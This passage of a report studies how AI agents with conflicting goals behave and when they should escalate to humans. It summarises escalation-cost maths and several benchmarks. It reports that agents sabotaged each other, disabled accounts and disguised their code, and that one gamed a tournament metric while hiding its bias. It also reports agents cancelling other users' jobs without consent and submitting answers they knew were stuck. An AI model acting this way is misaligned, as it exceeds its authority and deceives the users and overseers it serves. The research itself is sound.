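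The controller didn't know what TCAS had ordered. TCAS didn't send its instructions to the ground, and the controller missed the Boeing crew's radio report, which came 23 seconds after TCAS's instruction to descend.

An attempt at escalation also failed. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich. The main lines were out of service until 55 seconds before the collision, and nobody answered the calls that registered after that. The Zurich controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and didn't know that maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert. An escalation policy therefore needs a regularly tested second channel and a way to tell whether the recipient can respond.

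### When asking is worth the cost

Not every doubtful case justifies interrupting someone. A simple rule is to escalate when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the automatic rule is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000 and asking costs $850. If the automatic rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $500 and the system should act. At 30%, the expected loss is $1,500 and it should ask. The break-even point is 850/5,000, or 17%.

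DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the best threshold for an agent that knows its chance of error. They assume that asking has a fixed cost and always leads to the right answer.

Irreversibility changes the result mainly by raising L, the loss from a mistake. If an operator can undo the mistake within the hour, the loss might be only $1,000, and asking is worthwhile only if the rule has at least an 85% chance of being wrong. If the action deletes the only copy of customers' orders and the loss is $100,000, the break-even point falls to 0.85%. No agent can reliably tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 1% chance, so it makes more sense to require approval for every such deletion than to do the calculation each time.

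If the system can take a reversible holding action that limits the harm while it waits, asking might cost $250 instead of $850. The break-even point would then fall to 5%, and the 10% case would be worth escalating. Where waiting does irreversible harm, as in the seconds before a collision, asking may be worse than making a mistake.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. An agent that believes its chance of error is 10% when it is 30% will act at an expected cost of $1,500, when asking would have cost $850. The opposite mistake costs less in this example, because the agent spends $850 to avoid an expected loss of $500. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and also finds that success depends on how well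 the weaker model's confidence matches its actual chance of success.

Past rulings predict how often people would overrule the automatic decision better than an agent's confidence does, but a precise estimate requires many rulings. If managers overruled the automatic decision in 3 of 30 cases, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%, which includes the break-even point. Escalated cases are probably harder than average, so the system should also send people a random sample of routine ones.

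### Tests of whether agents ask at the right time

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The prompt included a statistical rule of thumb and how often it was right. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

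GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the predicted chance of being right was 53%. For GPT-5-nano, this threshold was 91%. In the example above, it should be 83%. If the models behaved the same way there, GPT-5-mini would usually act when the chance of error was 30%, though it should ask, and GPT-5-nano would ask slightly more often than not when the chance of error was 10%, though it should act. Two other models would escalate most cases even if the predictions were perfect. Models also overrated themselves in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

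Some models chose better when the prompt stated how much worse an error was than asking for help. When an error counted as four times as bad, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time without that information, 75.8% with it, and 87.1% when it also had more time to reason. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it had both the information and the extra time. After special training, Qwen made the right choice essentially every time, but the prompt gave its chance of being right, so a short program could have done the same arithmetic. When the prompt omitted that figure, Qwen invented one, and its score fell to about 84%.

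Real work seldom comes with such a figure, and an agent may not even notice that something is wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task contained three to five obstacles, most of which an agent would discover only after starting work. Of all the obstacles, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions, such as one requirement to keep every confidence rating for a security flaw and another to show only the strongest. The agent could question a simulated human, which gave the answer if the question addressed one of the obstacles.

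This table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

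The drop is partly due to strict scoring, because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four obstacles would resolve all four in only 41% of attempts. But in the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 61% of the obstacles, and GPT-5.4 resolved only 23%.

When the GPT models failed, they rarely noticed that anything was missing and carried on with false assumptions. Claude often did notice, and in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A monitor that detects such admissions could escalate some of these cases.

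Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' ranking for the test lists Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

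### Too many cases

An agent that always asks at the right time can still ask more often than people can answer. Suppose each pair of agents has a 0.5% chance per hour of a conflict that needs a human. Agents form pairs in the same way as policies, so with n agents the expected number of cases an hour is

0.005 × n(n − 1)/2.

For 40 agents, this is 3.9, and for 400 it is 399.

If a case takes ten minutes on average, one operator can settle six an hour, and 400 agents would need 67 operators. Even 40 agents can cause delays. If four cases arrive an hour, a standard queueing model with random arrivals and handling times gives an average time from alert to answer of 1/(6 − 4) hours, or 30 minutes. One operator would often miss the ten-minute limit in the cluster's policy.

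The calculation assumes that any two agents can conflict. If each of the 400 agents shares resources with only 20 others, there are 4,000 pairs and about 20 cases an hour. Dividing a system into separate parts therefore reduces the load more than hiring operators does.

Batching escalations helps when many conflicts have the same cause. If a budget cut puts 30 agents in conflict with the same cap, the finance director should get one question about the cap instead of 30 about machines. Batching unrelated conflicts saves less time and delays the earliest ones, so it suits only conflicts where the agents can wait in a safe state.

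The system can propose turning repeated rulings into rules. For example, if the manager has allowed 70 machines on each of the last five Friday afternoons, the rule could allow up to 70 on Fridays from 2 to 6 pm. It should require the finance director's approval, because it changes the cap, and should expire after a few months. People under pressure tend to write much broader rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active command-line users of its programming agent had written standing rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which allows it to do almost anything.

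Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

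The testers were working in a test environment, where they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check. People may take more care over a conflict in their own company. But the result shows how much the cost rule depends on real review. If a reviewer catches only a share s of errors, asking is worthwhile when

s × p × L > c.

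If an agent has a 30% chance of making a $5,000 error and the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, asking the reviewer costs $850 and prevents an expected loss of $204. The reviewer would have to catch at least 57% of errors for asking to be worth the cost.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the requests to carry out single actions. People probably think harder about a proposal than about one of many yes-or-no prompts, though plans may also contain more to object to. This is a reason to ask fewer, larger questions with real alternatives, like options A and B in the manager's message. A company can also include an occasional test case with a known wrong option to check whether its operators still read what they approve.

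### Where people belong

Charalambides and colleagues involve people at the start. An administrator corrects static conflicts by hand and writes the rules for correcting dynamic ones in advance, because there is no time to ask anyone once the system is running.

Janz and colleagues place an operator after the automatic layers to handle emergent conflicts that get past them. They argue that a system built on the assumption that people can foresee every conflict will fail on emergent ones.

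The two positions can be combined. In the second design, the system has already gone back to the last configuration that worked, so the operator doesn't have to answer within milliseconds. The number of conflicts to escalate is a harder problem. Janz and colleagues believe that emergent conflicts dominate live operation, but they warn that using the last layer for routine work is expensive. They also expect people to have fewer chances to catch what the design missed as agents become more independent.

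They also want people to review any resolution with significant operational consequences, but don't specify whether before or after the change. Reversibility is a sensible way to decide. The system can make a reversible change and let a person review it later, but a person should approve an irreversible change first if there is time. When an irreversible decision has to be made in seconds, people can contribute only by setting the rules beforehand, as BFU recommended for TCAS.

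### When the agent has to decide alone

Sometimes no rule fits and nobody can answer in time. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, set out what an agent would need to know to handle such a conflict as people would expect. Their process has five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Work out what type of conflict it is.
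3. Look for information that might be relevant.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry it out and monitor whether the conflict ends.

In one example, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once, and an uncrewed naval ship can reach only one in time. The ship has the same duty to all four, so a priority rule can't help, and the agent has to find some other difference between them. In 1,000 simulated attacks, choosing the vessel where intervention had the highest expected benefit saved more ransom money than choosing the nearest vessel or the most valuable one.

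A second example shows the limits of such calculations. The ship has urgent orders to return to port, but a sailor has fallen overboard and fuel is running low. Under a policy of weighing rescue against return, the ship will sometimes abandon a sailor it has spotted, which most people would find unacceptable. A policy that lets the ship give up the search but never leave a sailor it has spotted did almost as well in the simulation.

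From these cases, Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Constraints, and different ways to interpret them | Treating the duty to stop every attack as a question of expected benefit |
| Preferences that depend on the situation | Rescue becomes an absolute duty once the sailor is in sight |
| Possible uses of the available equipment | A drone meant for tracking lifeboats can mark a drifting object while the ship deals with pirates |
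| An up-to-date picture of the situation | Some merchant vessels now have water cannons and can defend themselves |
| The quality of information | A memo from command about the cannons deserves more trust than a social media post |
| What would help to settle the conflict | Ranking duties is useless if all four are the same duty |
| The structure of the conflict | The ship is short of time, not uncertain about its orders |

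Jones and colleagues consider all seven necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. None of the ten earlier approaches they reviewed covers them all. The researchers wrote the decision strategies that the simulations compare and didn't ask people what the ship should do, so the list is an argument about requirements rather than a tested design.

None of the five steps involves asking a person. The cost rule would fit between the fourth and the fifth, when the agent has compared its options and can estimate how likely the best one is to be wrong. If the ship has a radio link and the sailor isn't yet in sight, the captain of the nearest crewed vessel may be able to answer before the fuel runs low.

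## Experiments with language-model agents whose goals conflict

The naval ship in the last example has to choose among its own duties. When several agents each have a single goal, none of them faces such a choice, and the conflict appears only in how their actions affect each other's work. Recent experiments show how language models behave in that situation and which remedies from the earlier sections help.

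### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They had four hours to migrate a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python to another language. All three worked on the same backend, on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each Claude model tested.

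The three goals are a hard contradiction, because a single backend can't be migrated entirely to three languages. The conflict is also static, since anyone who read the three instructions together would have noticed it, but each agent had only one of them.

With every model, the agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. They shut down competing programs, disabled other agents' accounts and disguised their code as another agent's. Some of the sabotage ran automatically in a loop.

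Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, or about 118 of 120. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours.

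The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster. In a real company, an hour of sabotage could do damage that a later truce wouldn't repair.

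In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others were following different instructions, removed their malicious code and asked for a human. Under a good escalation policy, they would have asked as soon as they discovered each other.

The agents could use force because they had enough control over the shared machine to revoke each other's access. A reference monitor like the one Moffett and Sloman describe could have blocked those commands, whatever the agents believed about each other. But neither a reference monitor nor a truce settles which language to use.

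### Tournaments without the users

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents did choose a language, by holding a tournament to compare the application's performance in each one. The winner took over the backend. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent looked for metrics that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

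As a tie-breaker, the tournament produces one winner, and every agent accepts the same result. But it is open to manipulation because one of the contestants helped choose the measure.

It also doesn't address the users' reasons for their instructions, which may have nothing to do with speed. One user might want TypeScript because the whole team knows it, and another might want Go because the company's other services use it. The agents ended their own conflict without resolving the one between the users' instructions, and nobody had asked the users which of them should give way.

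The agents' behaviour is still much better than sabotage, and performance figures would be useful to whoever has to decide. The agents could have run the same tournament, left the Python backend in place and sent the results to the users as a recommendation. They had no authority to concede on their users' behalf, and they needed it for a tournament as much as for a negotiation.

All three agents were also copies of one model. An argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the others, so truces may be harder to reach between agents from different developers.

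### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In the migration experiment, at most one user can get what they asked for. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied milder conflicts, in which the users can't all have everything but a sensible compromise exists. They built 77 scenarios in four environments:

| Environment | Scenarios | What the users share | Measure of success |
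|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 25 | An overnight allowance for running AI jobs | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan |
| Merge queue | 3 | Machines that test code before a release | Value of the code changes merged in time, compared with the best possible plan |
| Clinic | 24 | A fully booked calendar | Share of urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked |
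| Personal assistant | 25 | A group order or booking | How often the result honours one user's stated request |

All the scenarios except the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator, one agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had their own agent. Agents in a team could usually message each other, but the researchers also tested silent teams.

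### A shared token budget

In one scenario, four researchers have queued 92 jobs for the night. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a decision about a product launch. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa's work can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, so anyone who has read all four requests can easily find a reasonable plan.

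If nobody intervenes, the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, which exhausts the budget in a little over five hours. By then, Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs are each about a third done, and unfinished jobs have no value.

Across the 25 scenarios, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams 12%, compared with 64% and 32% for their coordinators. Silent teams achieved 7% and 2%. Paliskara and colleagues set the jobs' values themselves, but when they rescored the runs with other values in the same order of priority, the coordinator won about as many scenarios as before.

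Most agents in teams of 16 never acted. The share of agents that took at least one action was 66% in teams of four and 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and 82% and 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. For Sonnet 5, that is about 2.6 active agents in a team of four and 1.6 in a team of 16. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

An agent's inactivity matters even when its user is willing to give way. Omar had told his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary, and Rosa had told hers to postpone the work if capacity was tight that night. If those two agents had followed their instructions, demand would have fallen to 126 million tokens, and only Viktor's less important runs would still have needed cutting.

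Other agents interfered too much. The system let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The interfering agents may have been supplying priorities that the team lacked, but no user had authorized them to. A company that looked only at the total value of finished jobs would not notice the interference.

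### Team leads and stated priorities

One remedy is to add a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of lead improved the Claude teams' scores at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, though the largest teams still had trouble.

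The comparison favours the lead, because it was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also forced the researchers to discard many runs, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs with Sonnet 5 in the strongest version.

The merge queue separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of having a priority order. Four users each want a code change merged before a release, and one or two machines must first test every change. In the tightest scenario, the changes need 130 minutes of testing but only 105 are available. The best plan is to merge a security fix and two other repairs and drop a text-formatting change.

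Every agent's notes already included a rule to merge the most valuable set of changes and let the least critical one slip. The teams rarely managed this. Of the pairs of changes they merged, 19% to 49% were in order of value, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinators.

The researchers tried several additions to the rule. Averaged over the three scenarios, the value of the merged changes, as a share of the best possible, was:

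| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |
| Team | 81% | 78% |
| Team told the release manager's priority order | 96% | 83% |
| Team told the order, with the last change standing down | 81% | 98% |
| Team and lead told the order | 76% | 83% |
| Team and lead told the order, with the lead cutting the last change at once | 97% | 97% |
| Team told to rank changes by value per minute of testing | 84% | 80% |
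| Team told to rank the same way, with value defined by what users said would happen if their change was late | 96% | 85% |

Combining a lead, a stated order and a cut-off worked for both models. The cut-off matters because an order alone doesn't stop the last agent from testing its change, which takes up time that a more important change needs. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone. Sonnet 5 agents needed an explicit instruction that the last agent should stand down, but the same instruction made Opus 5 teams perform worse.

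In the tightest scenario, adding a lead without any guidance reduced the result from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5, which suggests that an arbiter also needs a rule to apply.

The arrangements with a stated order had at most five runs per scenario, so small differences mean little. With five runs, one that loses half the available value lowers the scenario's average by ten points. The coordinator also never received the order, so the table doesn't show that a team with an order is better than a coordinator with one.

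### Urgent patients in a full clinic

In the clinic, between 17 and 52 callers each have their own agent. All the appointments are taken, so an urgent patient can get one only if an agent moves a routine patient. The clinic's procedure explicitly allows this, as long as the agent finds the routine patient another appointment and tells them.

Sometimes one caller gives all the relevant facts, and sometimes they are scattered over several calls. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin has started an antibiotic that interacts with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the scattered version, he only asks to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while asking about her own inhaler.

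| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

Scattered facts hurt most teams, but Opus 5 did about equally badly in both versions, so they don't explain its failures. For 57% of the patients it missed in the scattered version, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. On the same runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 69.5% of patients when they could send messages and 81.0% when they couldn't. Agents that couldn't send messages could still read each other's notes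 on patients' records.

The clinic already had a suitable priority rule, so the researchers added instructions on how to carry it out. In the strongest version, each agent had to check the day's booked appointments before offering a patient anything else, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and make the booking before turning to other work. Across all 24 scenarios, this version raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinators' (84.3% and 74.2%), but the coordinators didn't receive the new instructions.

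The researchers had also screened the clinic scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed with 80% of patients. This screening may exaggerate the coordinators' original lead over the teams.

### Unread messages and group orders

The personal-assistant scenarios test whether a group's decision respects one member's request. In one of them, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and a restaurant offers expensive dishes that are certified gluten-free. In his notes, he asks the group not to buy them, because two plain gluten-free sides are enough for him and he wants the others to eat properly. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90.

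Over all 25 scenarios, coordinators honoured the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, while teams honoured it in 44% and 37%. Teams usually failed because the request reached the agent placing the order or booking too late. Agents received messages only at their next turn. Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it represented the person with the request or had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of runs, depending on the model, but had the request in its context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%.

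In 65% to 77% of team runs, agents also made changes that went against the request, such as adding a dish the user had declined. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about a user that none of its information supported. Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish whether either behaviour caused the poor results.

To test remedies, they repeated team runs that had failed. Some succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the first row is the baseline:

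| Change | Successful reruns, Opus 5 | Successful reruns, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Software blocks the order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and a sign-off from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving one agent sole control of the order did not help, because that agent could still act before reading its messages. The software block prevented this.

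In new runs, agents were given written house rules, such as not to change another person's items unless that person's agent agreed. The rules raised the teams' success rates to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' rates. Even with the rules, when agents changed another user's items against the request, over 90% of the changes came before any message from that user's agent.

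### Lessons for rules fixed in advance

"Merge the most valuable set of changes" is a rule fixed in advance, but the agents still had to work out which changes were most valuable, and they seldom did. The release manager's order meant they didn't have to work this out, but it ranked four particular changes, so someone would have to write a new order for every release.

A company could instead rank types of work, with security fixes first, then faults that block customers, then internal faults, then documentation. This ranking would have put the four changes in the tightest scenario in the right order, and the company could write it long before knowing what the changes were. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

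A fixed order of priority should also include a rule for when lower-ranked agents must stop. Without one, an agent in last place may keep using the shared resource. In the migration experiment, ranking the three languages would help only if two of the agents then stopped work and told their users why. If software can check a condition, such as whether an agent has unread messages, having the software enforce it is safer than asking agents to follow it.

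These remedies can't yet be copied from one system to another. A lead helped with the token budget, did harm in the merge queue when it had no guidance, and didn't help with group orders. Scripts and language models played all the users, so the experiments didn't show how agents handle people who complain about losing a place in the queue or change their minds halfway through. A coordinator may also be unavailable because the users work for different companies. Where there is one, it has to serve people with conflicting requests, and many models did this poorly on Muses-Bench.

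### Coding agents with compatible tasks

Agents can also fail when their tasks are fully compatible. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the researchers had checked that both features could work together. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a separate test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

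Messages between agents reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly improve success. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on how the features should work together. They also broke promises that their partners had no way to check. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the researchers suggest both contract-like agreements between agents and ways to verify such promises.

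Scores have since risen. In results from May 2026, CooperBench (2026) lists a success rate of 51% for pairs of GPT-5.5 agents, 56% for a single agent and 61% for a team of a lead and a member that shared a task list and notes. The lead combined the two features, so the lead was a single point of failure. In 87% of this team's failures, the combined code was too broken for any tests to start.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that more closely resembles the migration experiment. In its "contradictory" tasks, two developers request changes to the same code that fail if simply combined, although a joint solution exists. With Claude Opus 4.8, one agent that knew both requests succeeded in 62% of these tasks, while two agents unaware of each other succeeded in 16%. The success rate was 26%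 when the two agents were told about each other and 20% to 22% when they could exchange messages through a shared file, but these differences could be due to chance.

Taking turns worked much better. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, the pair succeeded in 54% of tasks, at about the same cost as working in parallel. But with hundreds of agents, the wait would be too long. Taking turns also works only if each agent preserves the previous one's work. Agents overwrote earlier edits in 30% of hand-offs when they could see who had made them, compared with 15% when they couldn't. Mediratta and colleagues found signs that the agents took these edits for failed attempts at their own task, much as the agents in the migration experiment took each other's work for obstruction. Taking turns wouldn't have solved the migration conflict, because the last agent would have replaced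 the other two languages with its own.

The highest CooperBench score for two equal agents comes from *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's system, agents propose rules after repeated failures, and software enforces the rules that the group adopts. One rule requires a review and up-to-date tests before anyone merges a change to an interface that other code relies on. The pairs succeeded in 79.1% of tasks, excluding 183 that the researchers considered broken. With the same exclusions, the best earlier results were 59.1% for equal agents and 74.4% for a team with a lead.

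Du and colleagues also gave one set of these rules to new teams working on other software. The teams passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Enforcement probably helps, but the size of its advantage over text alone is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points).
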